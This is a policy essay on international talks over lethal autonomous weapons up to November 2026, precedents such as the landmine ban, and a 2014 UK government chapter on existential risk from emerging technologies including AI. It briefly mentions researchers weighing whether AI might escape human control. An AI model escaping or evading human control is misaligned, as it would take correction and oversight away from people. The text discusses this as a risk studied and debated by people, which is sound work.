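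Opponents who lack the votes to defeat a resolution can still weaken it, because its sponsors want as many supporters as possible. Stop Killer Robots (2024) complained that a small number of states, most of them with an interest in developing the weapons, had greatly lowered the ambition of the 2024 text and kept a treaty mandate out of it. The text kept the New York talks, which Stop Killer Robots valued because no state could block them by withholding consensus and because diplomats could discuss ethics and human rights, which the CCW had largely left aside. Voting for such talks, or even for negotiations, doesn't commit a government to sign any resulting treaty.

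### Two bans that worked

Campaigners often cite the bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel landmines as precedents. Rosert and Sauer examined both to see whether the same methods would work against autonomous weapons.

CCW states banned blinding lasers in October 1995, before the weapons had spread. Blindness is easy to imagine, and the ban's supporters stressed that the injury was permanent and no prosthesis could help. The Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments with medical and military evidence instead of shaming them in public. The United States opposed a ban at first, then adopted its own policy against using the weapons and became a leading supporter of the ban.

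The United States also got the wording it wanted. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, but the protocol covers only weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies could keep the lasers they used to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes damaged someone's eyes. The major powers gave up very little under the ban, so it is a less encouraging precedent than campaigners suggest.

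Landmines were harder to ban, because armies already relied on them and considered them legitimate. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, launched in 1992, grew to more than a thousand organisations. Doctors in field hospitals supplied figures on the injured, photographers took pictures of them, and researchers produced studies disputing that mines made much difference to the outcome of wars. When the states in the CCW agreed only to restrict mines, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban outside it.

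In this "Ottawa process" a two-thirds majority could adopt decisions, and only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights. Governments finished the treaty in 14 months and signed it in December 1997. China, India and Russia stayed away, while the United States took part but tried to weaken the text. The treaty has nonetheless almost ended the trade in anti-personnel mines. Rosert and Sauer cite research finding that even countries outside it largely complied.

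### Why autonomy is harder to stigmatise

In 2020, Rosert and Sauer thought the campaign had copied these successes too closely. It had the coalition and the expertise, but autonomous weapons were a different kind of target.

| | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical injury | Blindness | Lost limbs | None |
| What a ban has to identify | A device | A device | A function that many weapons can have |
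| Legal principle at stake | No unnecessary suffering | Attackers must tell soldiers from civilians | No clear breach of existing law |
| Leading governments | Sweden, France | Canada | None |

Autonomy comes in degrees, and engineers can add it to almost any weapon. A drone that picks its own targets may look just like one that a pilot flies, and one drone may operate both ways on a single mission. People find it easier to condemn a weapon when they can identify it and describe what it does to its victims. A survivor of an autonomous attack has no distinctive wound and may never learn whether a person or a program chose the target.

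The name "killer robots" partly makes up for this because it is memorable and frightening. But it also suggests science fiction, which opponents have used to argue that a ban would be premature. Early supporters of a laser ban had the same problem in the 1970s, when diplomats classed lasers as future weapons and focused instead on napalm, which was already burning people.

The campaign's main legal argument, that machines could not tell civilians from fighters, carried a further risk. Others had said the same of landmines, which will never be able to make that distinction, but recognition software improves every year. If it became better at this than soldiers are, the argument would start to support using the machines, much as Ronald Arkin expected when he opposed a ban.

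### Three proposals, six years on

Rosert and Sauer suggested that the campaign change its argument, its demand and its approach to the CCW. They would base the argument on human dignity, because a machine that decides to kill someone treats that person as an object, however accurate the machine is. This is a good reason to prohibit weapons that target people but a poor one to restrict weapons that target tanks, and it gives a government that doesn't share the moral premise no legal reason to accept the argument.

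They would demand a duty to keep weapons under human control instead of a ban on a category that nobody could define. This advice has held up best. The campaign had already started to adopt the idea in 2019, and by September 2026 even Russia and the United States had accepted a text that requires control and human judgement, though they disagree with the campaign about what these involve.

Rosert and Sauer proposed reforming the CCW instead of leaving it. States follow the consensus rule by tradition, and the convention does not necessarily require it, so campaigners could press for majority votes. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a related route through Article 8 of the convention. Any state or group of states may propose a new protocol in writing. The UN secretary-general then asks all the parties for their views, and if at least 65 of the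 128 agree, a negotiating conference open to every country follows.

There may already be enough states to force a conference on Russia and the United States. Human Rights Watch reports that by September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them CCW members. Some might still hesitate, since calling for talks is much easier than starting them over a great power's objection.

Rosert and Sauer advised against leaving the CCW partly because the campaign was too weak to succeed elsewhere. In 2020 only 30 CCW states backed a ban, most of them in the global South, and former disarmament leaders such as Norway and Canada had kept fairly quiet. By 2026 support for negotiations had more than doubled, and Norway was helping to organise that support. This removes one of their reasons for staying in the CCW, although their comparison of three cases could not show how many supporters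 would be enough or how much any single factor mattered.

### What the experts agreed in September, and what they cut

The experts adopted their report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. In den Bosch had worked on it through 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Agreement was still uncertain hours before the end because of resistance from the United States and Russia, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

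The points the states agreed on are modest but new. After more than a decade of failed attempts, they settled on a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. They affirmed that the laws of war apply to these weapons, that complying with those laws requires control and human judgement, and that nobody can pass responsibility on to a machine. They also listed measures to reduce risk.

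IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post account of the last day of the talks. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document behind closed doors, after officials had switched off the UN's cameras and asked campaigners to leave. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations. According to Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, one of the newspaper's sources called the result "death by a thousand small cuts".

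The deletions went to the centre of what campaigners mean by human control:

- The draft had called for weapons to be predictable and reliable, and for people to be able to explain and trace what they did. All four requirements went.
- A clause under which a person would have checked certain targets identified by AI before an attack also went.
- So did the references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.
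- The draft had referred to international law in general. The final text covers only international humanitarian law, the part that governs armed conflict, and so leaves out human rights law.

Article 36 put predictable technology first on its list of what human control depends on. Without that requirement, governments can endorse human judgement and still buy weapons that operators can't predict well enough to judge when to use them.

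States described the result differently when they met the following week to prepare for the Review Conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript, records Austria's complaint that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute. Norway regretted losing a rule that a person must authorise major changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Germany thought the result excellent given the many ways the talks could have collapsed. The American delegate praised the text and said that the group had run out of time on other questions, such as when to review a weapon after modifying it.

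Although Brazil, Mexico and Human Rights Watch had lost the most, all three thought the remaining elements were enough to begin negotiations. The Red Cross delegate said the experts' mandate was "finished, concluded, finalised and done" and that the only sensible next step was to write the instrument the elements were for.

### What each side wanted

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama went into the November conference proposing to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. The campaign wanted the same timetable. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told The Guardian that 15 months was enough to negotiate a treaty, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, a Romanian account of the newspaper's report.

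The number of states that supported the seven depends on what is counted. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 that have at some time expressed support for a binding instrument, while the 76 are those ready to negotiate now. At the conference, around 100 backed binding rules within a short time, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) proposes banning weapons whose effects users cannot predict and weapons that target people directly. The restrictions on other weapons would be like those in the experts' 2025 draft. The campaign complains that the experts never properly addressed weapons that target people.

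Russia holds that existing law already covers these weapons and needs no adaptation. Its delegate told the September meeting that the weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, gives a more practical reason in Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*. Moscow fears that rules written for killer robots would also cover highly automated weapons it already has, so it wants to settle what the rules would cover before anyone sets a date for signing them. The request is fair in principle, because the ships' guns that shoot down missiles fit many definitions of an autonomous weapon, but the experts had just agreed on a description and Russia had accepted it.

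The United States also prefers existing law, applied through testing, legal reviews and rules for operators. It offered to write non-binding guidelines, and IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that the work would have taken five years under its plan. A Pentagon directive requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, but the new version had not appeared by late September. According to Kozyulin's summary, Israel argues that autonomy alone does not make a weapon unlawful, because legality depends on the conditions of its use and on what people do in the process. Campaigners who want restrictions on time, area and targets could accept much of that argument, but they disagree with Israel about whether those restrictions should be law.

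The positions of other military powers are less clear. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations speaks of China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity". China abstained in October, yet The Guardian listed it in November among countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. News reports also contradict each other on France and Germany. The American broadcaster NPR counted both among the countries demanding a strict timetable for binding rules, while The Guardian counted both among the opponents of binding law. In September the French delegate had made a statement that diplomats on either side could have taken as support or opposition: the next mandate could be one for negotiations, but France would work with everyone towards a mandate that all could accept.

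### Five days in November

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to the role that observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, would play in the debate, and without its agreement the conference had no agenda. According to the German news agency DPA, Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the session, and no other state supported it. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its alleged use of autonomous weapons in Ukraine.

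The president of the conference, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, moved the talks behind closed doors. Several formal meetings never took place, and states did not get to review members' compliance with the convention's existing rules. The restrictions also kept out countries that are not CCW members, and on the last day Egypt's delegates shouted at Thöni in protest. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were obstructing deliberately, while the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept.

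On the final night, negotiators spent hours on a few words. Thöni said afterwards that some delegations refused to have "negotiate" in the mandate. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that states settled on "develop", while English-language accounts give the word as "elaborate". The conference ended after four in the morning on 21 November. Its decision gives the Group of Governmental Experts two years to elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend what legal force it should have, so a binding protocol is still possible.

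### A step forward or another delay

Thöni called this a significant achievement and proof that diplomacy could still produce results in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also called it a significant achievement, but acknowledged that it could also be seen as falling short, since Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of the year. Anews quotes her as saying that the possibility of a binding instrument "is still open; it's not closed".

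The campaign called the mandate "watered-down". The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International accused states of putting the problem off for two more years, and that Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

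The wording partly supports the optimists. In 2021 the CCW agreed to elaborate "possible measures", in 2023 to formulate elements of an instrument, and in 2026 to elaborate the instrument itself. Diplomats use "elaborate" for writing treaties. The committee that produced the UN's 2024 cybercrime convention was asked to "elaborate" it, but its mandate specified a convention from the start, and its members could vote if they failed to agree.

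The experts have neither advantage. In 2028 the governments that removed "negotiate" will be able to remove "binding" too, and they will have had two more years to develop their weapons. Nothing in November suggests that Russia will have changed its mind by then. The United States might, since it has changed its position before, on lasers and in the UN votes, but that change would come from Washington, not from better drafting in Geneva.

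### Leaving the CCW or staying

Some observers and former military officials now say that states should be ready to negotiate outside the CCW. Governments have done so successfully twice, for the landmine treaty and for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Only 25 states had endorsed the declaration that preceded the cluster munitions talks, about a third of the number now ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. CCW members have not banned a weapon since blinding lasers in 1995, although they agreed on a protocol about clearing unexploded munitions in 2003.

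In September, Singapore made the clearest case for keeping the talks where they were. Its delegate accepted that many people regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said that a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. South Korea and India warned of rival sets of rules. South Africa wanted negotiations to start at once, but it too cautioned against moving them elsewhere.

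The landmine treaty changed the behaviour of countries that never joined, which seems to answer Singapore's objection. But it did so through stigma, which only works if people can tell that the weapon was used. A mine in a field is evidence that an army has used mines, but when a drone hits a truck, outsiders usually can't tell whether a pilot chose the truck. A government outside a treaty on autonomous weapons could therefore use them and deny it.

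European countries have also recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia, according to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026). These governments had kept to the ban for years, and they left when they thought they might have to fight an enemy not bound by it. They would have at least as strong a reason to stay out of a treaty on autonomous drones, which may be more useful to them than mines.

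On the other hand, keeping the military powers in the talks has required large concessions. The September text shows what they will accept when they can delete whatever they dislike, and so far they have accepted no new legal duty. A treaty among willing states would at least bind its members' armies and arms makers, and could ban exports. It would also define human control precisely, and other governments could later copy that definition into their own military rules. It would do little to restrain Russia, but the CCW does little to restrain it either.

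Article 8 offers a middle course. A majority could call a conference under the CCW's own rules, every country could attend, and no single state could prevent it from opening. The major powers might stay away, as three of them did from the Ottawa process, and like any treaty a new protocol would bind only the states that joined it. But those powers would still have had the chance to take part, which might satisfy governments such as South Africa's that want negotiations within the CCW.

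If the ban on blinding lasers is the model, delay is a problem, because that ban came before the weapons had spread. People disagree about how much time is left. The Red Cross says that autonomous weapons are already a reality and spreading fast, while experts cited by DPA in November saw no evidence yet that anyone was using fully autonomous lethal ones. They disagree partly because they define the weapons differently, and partly because it is hard to tell from a wreck whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

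States that want a treaty don't have to decide before 2028 whether to negotiate it outside the CCW. Until then, they can take part in the experts' work while drafting a stronger text and recruiting governments for a conference elsewhere. In den Bosch described a breakaway treaty as a risk, and Russia told the September meeting that discussing these weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive". Russia can veto any decision in the CCW but not a treaty negotiated outside it, so a credible plan to negotiate elsewhere may be one of the few things Russia's opponents can bargain with.

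## The 2014 British government report on innovation and risk

In November 2014, two months before Stuart Russell's letter on research priorities, the British government published *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), a chapter on how new technologies, including AI, might end humanity. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two Oxford philosophers, wrote it for Mark Walport, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. They were contributing to an official's own project, so they had readers in government, though nobody there had to agree with them. Campaigners in Geneva, by contrast, have to find diplomats who will listen.

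### Two volumes with one title

A few days before the report came out, Walport explained the project to MPs in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2014). He had faced disputes over innovation and risk since his first day in the job, on subjects such as genetically modified (GM) crops, pesticides and flooding. He borrowed his method from the chief medical officer, Sally Davies. He gathered experts, held seminars to settle the scope and had the experts contribute chapters. He and his deputy, Claire Craig, then wrote a summary with recommendations.

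The results appeared on 19 November, according to the Oxford Martin School, where Ord was a fellow. Both volumes are titled *Innovation: Managing Risk, Not Avoiding It*. The short one is the report itself (Walport and Craig, 2014). The long one (Government Office for Science, 2014) collects the evidence in twelve chapters and more than two dozen case studies. According to a notice at the front of the long volume, the views in it "do not represent policy of any government or organisation". The short volume was an adviser's report and did not bind ministers either.

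### What the adviser made of it

Walport and Craig argue that Britain needs innovation for growth, health and security, and that people debating it worry too much about the risks of acting and too little about the risks of not acting. For example, stricter rules have helped make new drugs so expensive to develop that patients with uncommon diseases miss out on treatments.

The report argues that officials should judge particular uses of a technology, along with the alternatives. According to the report, it makes sense to ask whether people might inhale a certain nanoparticle from a household product, but not whether nanotechnology is good or bad. The report also argues that people should stop confusing hazard with risk. Bleach in a kitchen cupboard is a hazard, but it poses no risk unless somebody might come into contact with it.

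Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious damage to health or the environment. Walport and Craig complain that the principle was once a holding position until more evidence came in, but has gradually become "a stop sign".

A chapter on human extinction does not fit easily into this argument, and Walport and Craig give it one paragraph. They warn readers about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences that threaten the human race. They accept that there is a "very narrow class" of extreme risks about which little evidence exists, and that for these "we must constantly scan the horizon". They add that the earliest humans opened Pandora's box when they discovered fire.

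None of their formal recommendations concerns extinction, and they do not mention AI. They adopted Beckstead and Ord's most modest request, but in a passage that mainly warns against exaggerated fears. Two days after publication, the Royal Society of Biology's *Innovation and GM* (2014) treated the passage as such a warning, quoting what it says about Pandora's box as advice for people discussing new technologies such as GM crops.

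Their rule about particular uses is also hard to apply to the AI that worried Beckstead and Ord, which would think and plan across every domain that humans can. A regulator can ask which gene a GM crop contains and what it is for, but a general-purpose system has no single use to assess. Walport and Craig's category of "platform" innovations, which they illustrate with nanotechnology, comes closer. Existing rules govern these innovations well enough at first, but the innovations may later allow uses that raise new questions.

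### The arithmetic of survival

Beckstead and Ord begin by agreeing that technology deserves much of the credit for Britain's progress over 150 years, in which average incomes rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. These gains already account for the harm done by accidents along the way. But a good record cannot rule out a new kind of disaster large enough to end this progress.

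They then argue that the existential risks people create are probably greater than natural ones, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. They judge the natural risk by how long humans have survived. If a species has the same chance *p* of dying out in every century, its chance of lasting *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were 1 in 500 per century, their chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8%, so the real risk is probably lower.

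Beckstead and Ord repeat the calculation for *Homo erectus*, an ancestor of modern humans that lasted about 1.8 million years. A risk of 1 in 5,000 per century gives a 2.7% chance of surviving 18,000 centuries. They write that both results are below 2%, but only the first is. A risk of about 1 in 4,600 per century would bring the second below 2%, so the error makes almost no difference to the argument.

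A more serious problem is that anyone who does this calculation belongs to a species that has survived, however dangerous its past was, so human survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Fossils of other species help with this problem. Beckstead and Ord put the median lifetime of a mammal species at 2.2 million years, which corresponds to an extinction risk of about 1 in 32,000 per century if the risk is constant. Humans should be harder to wipe out than most mammals because they live on every continent and can store food.

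Human-made risks have no comparable record. Beckstead and Ord cite President Kennedy, who later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". They doubt that humanity could get through 500 or 5,000 centuries without a global catastrophe of this kind. Their argument is persuasive for catastrophes, but Kennedy was guessing at the odds of a war, which many people might survive. The figures for natural risks are for extinction, so they are not directly comparable with his estimate.

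The lack of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2014 does not show that the risk was low either. If the risk had been 50% per century, the chance of avoiding one over that period would still have been 62%.

The chapter's best evidence concerns engineered diseases. In 2001 Australian researchers modified mousepox, which does not normally kill mice, and accidentally produced a strain that killed 60% of them, even mice that were immune to the original. By 2003 another team had raised the death rate to 100%, though it also found treatments. A natural virus that killed all its hosts would die out with them, but someone designing a weapon could ignore that limit.

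### Twenty-nine replies and a sceptical panel

Beckstead and Ord had only opinions as evidence about AI. In 2012 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Only 29 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of this happening by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070.

The survey also asked what such machines would mean for humanity. Beckstead and Ord report that the median respondent gave a 20% chance to an extremely good outcome, 40% to a good one, 19% to a neutral one, 13% to a bad one and 8% to an "extremely bad" one, which the survey described as an existential catastrophe. These figures are probably averages, because they add up to exactly 100 and medians seldom do. A few very worried respondents could therefore account for the 8%. If three had answered 80% and the other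 26 had answered zero, the average would have been just over 8%.

Beckstead and Ord warn against taking the numbers at face value. Researchers who build AI are not experts in forecasting its effects on society, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record. The percentages express the respondents' personal confidence, not an objective chance. The 29 who replied may also have differed from the 71 who did not. Later surveys reduced this problem by reaching many more researchers.

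An earlier group of about 20 leading researchers had come to a different view. They met in February 2009 under the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, to discuss the social effects of their work. Some of them considered whether machines might rapidly improve and whether they might escape human control. They reported "overall skepticism" about both, and suggested telling the public how unlikely these outcomes were. But they also wanted more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, which is close to what Russell and thousands of others asked for in 2015.

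Beckstead and Ord value the panel's work but object that none of its members held the concerns it was judging and that it gave no reasons for its scepticism. They also doubt that it reported the field's opinion accurately, because some of the survey's respondents were worried and Russell had begun to speak publicly about existential risk. The objection about missing reasons is fair, but the one about accuracy is weaker, because 29 survey replies and one professor's public statements cannot establish what the field thought either. Opinion may also have changed in the three years between the panel and the survey.

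### A small request

Beckstead and Ord conclude that when some experts see a serious danger and others do not, "it is impossible to rule out the possibility of a genuine risk". They do not decide which side was right, and therefore ask for deeper investigation and for the government to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon-scanning.

Walport compared horizon-scanning to birdwatching when he spoke to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. Officials look around broadly with binoculars, and if they spot something interesting, they use a telescope, which stands for a longer study. Beckstead and Ord were asking the government to include AI in the broad scan.

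"Impossible to rule out" would be a poor reason by itself, because nobody can rule out an invasion from space either. Beckstead and Ord supply the other premise the argument needs later in the chapter. They say the stakes are so high that even a tiny probability makes the expected harm unacceptable, provided that the risk has some scientific plausibility. Worry among leading researchers arguably meets that condition.

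Granting the request would also have wasted only some officials' time if the sceptics turned out to be right. The same evidence would have been far too weak to justify a pause like the one the 2023 letter demanded, and Beckstead and Ord did not ask for one.

### Why politicians would neglect the risk

Governments often learn about risk from disasters. Walport and Craig mention the fires on the Piper Alpha oil platform and at King's Cross Underground station, which both prompted Britain to examine its rules and act. Beckstead and Ord point out that nobody can learn from an extinction, so governments would have to prepare for one on speculative evidence. They give four reasons why politics makes this difficult.

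- **Everyone benefits, whoever pays.** Britain had less than 1% of the world's population in 2014, so if it paid to reduce an existential risk, over 99% of the people it protected would live elsewhere. Every country has a reason to leave the expense to others. For some threats, a single country that refuses to cooperate could also undo much of what the rest achieve.
- **Precautions are speculative.** Nobody has seen the disaster, so it is hard to agree on what would prevent it.
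- **The costs are concentrated and the benefits are spread out.** A company knows what a new rule costs it and can lobby against it. The public will never know which catastrophe the rule prevented.
- **Many of the beneficiaries have not been born.** They cannot vote or write to a minister.

Walport and Craig write that a regulator who allows something harmful will probably be in deep trouble, while one who blocks something useful will probably suffer no consequences. These incentives would make regulators too strict, whereas Beckstead and Ord expect them to do too little.

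Both can be right. The same government could be too cautious about medicines and too careless about AI, because fear of blame makes governments most cautious when voters can see the harm and trace it to a decision. A minister whose agency approves a dangerous drug may have to face the victims' families. Extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry, and a near miss may never become public.

### A planet with one climate

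Beckstead and Ord's chapter includes a case study on geoengineering by Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Geoengineering means deliberately changing a planet-wide system such as the climate. One method would be to pump sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the Earth, and another would be to add iron to the oceans so that plankton absorb more carbon dioxide.

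They use geoengineering to show what makes extreme technological risks hard to govern. Geoengineering could do a great deal of good, but it carries a small chance of catastrophe that scientists can't easily estimate. The planet has only one climate, so no country could try the technology at full scale within its own borders. If people started spraying particles and suddenly stopped, temperatures might jump, so turning back could be dangerous. A single government or even a rich individual could make the decision for everybody. Once the technology exists, choosing not to use it would also have long-term consequences.

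Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh expected other technologies to be harder to govern than geoengineering in one respect. People can decline to use geoengineering, and in 2014 that was perhaps the default. But companies will develop a technology anyway if it can make a profit in the short term, and governments can at best steer it. This fits AI well, and by 2026 the signatories of Pacing the Frontier were saying much the same about their own industry.

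### Who chooses the direction?

Andy Stirling, a professor of science and technology policy at the University of Sussex, argued in the Government Office for Science's evidence volume that innovation can take many paths, and that societies are always choosing some and abandoning others. He thinks people wrongly talk about it as a race along a single track, in which the only question is how fast to go. He wants them to ask questions such as "which way?", "who says?" and "why?".

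Early choices can be hard to reverse. The designers of the QWERTY keyboard arranged the letters to slow typists down, because the metal arms of early typewriters jammed. People learned the layout and still use it on touchscreens, where jamming is no longer a problem. Companies can also lock in a technology deliberately, as carmakers did when they suppressed competing public transport. A regulator who asks only whether a product's risks are tolerable therefore accepts someone else's decision to make that product.

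Stirling also objects to treating everything unknown as a calculable risk. Sometimes the evidence does not support any single probability, people disagree about what counts as harm, or nobody has thought of the danger. He writes that putting one definite number on such surprises is "not just irrational but dangerous". This challenges Beckstead and Ord's argument from expected loss, which multiplies a probability by a loss. They partly avoid the objection by refusing to trust the survey's numbers, but they still need the probability of disaster to be more than negligible.

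Stirling recommends wider public participation, more responsibility for the people who develop technologies, and precaution, which he defends as a way to steer innovation rather than stop it. His examples come mostly from food and energy, but his question applies just as well to AI. Beckstead and Ord ask how governments should manage the dangers of machines that can do everything people can, while Stirling would also ask who decided to build them and which other research lost funding as a result. *Professor Andy Stirling writes chapter*, from the STEPS Centre, a research centre he co-directed, quotes him as calling it "both irrational and anti-democratic" to reduce such choices to being for or against whatever the most powerful interests favour.

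Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh raise the main difficulty for Stirling's argument. A careful public debate in Britain could change what British laboratories do, but a technology with global effects may come from a country that held no such debate.

Walport and Craig borrowed Stirling's questions about direction and who gains and loses. They did not take up his suspicion of powerful interests, and a dispute over fracking soon showed that Walport was far from endorsing the whole chapter. Stirling had listed innovations that turned out badly, including asbestos, thalidomide and tobacco, and had written that fracking was "arguably" a present-day example. The Guardian reported the comparison on 28 November. Vaughan (2014), in *Fracking could carry unforeseen risks as thalidomide and asbestos did*, named Stirling and his chapter. In another version, which Our World reprinted as *Fracking Risk Compared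 to Thalidomide and Asbestos in UK Report*, the argument appeared to be Walport's own.

In *Response to Guardian article on fracking*, Walport (2014) complained that the newspaper had picked one sentence from one evidence paper and misrepresented both the paper and his report. He added that good regulation could manage the environmental and geological risks of fracking in Britain. He was right that his report had not made the comparison, but Stirling had cautiously made it.

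Beckstead and Ord's chapter has the same status as Stirling's. The Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group where Beckstead worked, announced that the adviser's report had "included a chapter on existential risk". This is accurate if "report" covers both volumes, but concluding from it that the British government accepted the warning would be the mistake Walport complained about.

### What followed in Whitehall

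The Government Office for Science described the best-documented effects of Walport's report in its review of 2014–15. It said the report had influenced the debate about science advice in Europe, informed Britain's regulatory priorities in the EU, and led the research councils to draw up proposals for coordinating their work on risk. With 7,917 page views, the report was first on the office's list of popular publications, excluding its long-range Foresight studies. The office was assessing its own work, and it did not claim any effect on policy towards existential risk.

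Stirling had complained that official statistics did not show clearly enough how public research money was divided between competing options. He then gave evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which in February 2015 recommended more detailed statistics. The government replied that it had no plans to provide them, according to the committee's *Advanced genetic techniques for crop improvement* (2015). The committee also wanted a short public statement of how the government understood the precautionary principle. The government declined to write one and relied on a European Commission text from 2000, so it passed up a chance to correct the drift that Walport had complained about.

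The first clear result on AI came two years after the chapter, and from different evidence. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records a joint submission to a Commons inquiry from four organisations concerned with existential risk, including CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. Price separately asked for a standing body to monitor AI. In October 2016 the committee recommended a standing commission on AI, whose tasks would include advising on any limits needed on the technology's progress.

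The University of Oxford's *AI*, a submission to a national assessment of research, credits this recommendation to testimony by Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute. The submission does not list the 2014 chapter among the institute's achievements. The university had good reason to claim any influence it could, but the submission focused on Bostrom's work rather than Ord's or Beckstead's.

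The MPs wanted an institution but did not necessarily share the fear behind the request. Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reports that their interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled *Star Wars*, and that the machines of the time had narrow roles.

After that, the connection to the 2014 report is mostly guesswork. In its 2021 Integrated Review of security and foreign policy, the government promised to build resilience to "low probability, catastrophic-impact events", a phrase that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy* quotes with approval. Beckstead and Ord had used very similar words, and the Future of Humanity Institute reports that Ord once met a special adviser to the prime minister in Downing Street. But the Covid-19 pandemic is a simpler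 explanation for the promise, because it had just shown ministers the effects of a neglected catastrophic risk.

The chapter may also have helped as a credential, though that kind of help leaves no record. An official can more easily justify consulting a philosopher about existential risk if the philosopher has already written for the Chief Scientific Adviser.

There is better evidence that the system as a whole changed little. From October 2020, a House of Lords committee that included CSER's co-founder Martin Rees examined British risk planning and found weaknesses in preparations for unlikely but very damaging events. In Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), one member recalled joining the committee in the hope of dealing with existential risks from technologies such as AI. The member said the system was biased against unlikely, high-impact risks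 and had "rarely been thinking beyond a two-year timeframe".

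## Later reports to governments on AI risk

In 2014, Beckstead and Ord were guest contributors to a British government adviser's project on innovation in general. Since then, governments and parliaments have asked for whole reports on AI. They choose the authors in different ways, and only some authors are allowed to recommend policies.

| Report | Who asked for it | Authors | Evidence | Policy advice allowed? |
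|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proceed with Caution*, December 2023 | House of Lords | A cross-party committee of peers | 35 witnesses, nearly 70 written submissions | Yes |
| *Defense in Depth*, February 2024 | US State Department | Gladstone AI, a private firm | Over 200 interviews | Yes |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, June 2025 | Governor Gavin Newsom | Academics and think-tank researchers | Case studies, comments on a draft | Yes |
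| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, February 2026 | Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit | Over 30 writers, led by Yoshua Bengio | Research published before December 2025 | No |
| UN panel's preliminary report, July 2026 | UN General Assembly | 40 experts | Existing research | No |

### Peers and the Ministry of Defence

The House of Lords set up a committee on AI in weapon systems in January 2023. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that gave evidence, describes the inquiry in *Proceed with caution* (2023). The committee published its findings on 1 December, concluding that the Ministry of Defence had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe, responsible" in its use of AI.

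The government replied on 21 February 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Government response to Proceed with Caution* (2024). The UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) prints the peers' recommendations in groups, with an answer under each group.

The peers were most successful when they asked for openness about something that already existed. The ministry had an AI ethics panel, which had met six times since 2021, and the peers asked for its minutes, membership and terms of reference. The ministry admitted that it had "more to do" and promised to publish all three. It also agreed that people who use autonomous weapons need enough training to overrule them.

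The ministry offered less than the peers wanted on other points. The peers asked for annual figures on military AI spending. The ministry answered that AI is usually one component of a larger system, and that separating out its cost would be like pricing the AI in a smartphone. The peers also asked the government to engage with the public on autonomous weapons, and the ministry said that defence officials do not usually consult the general public.

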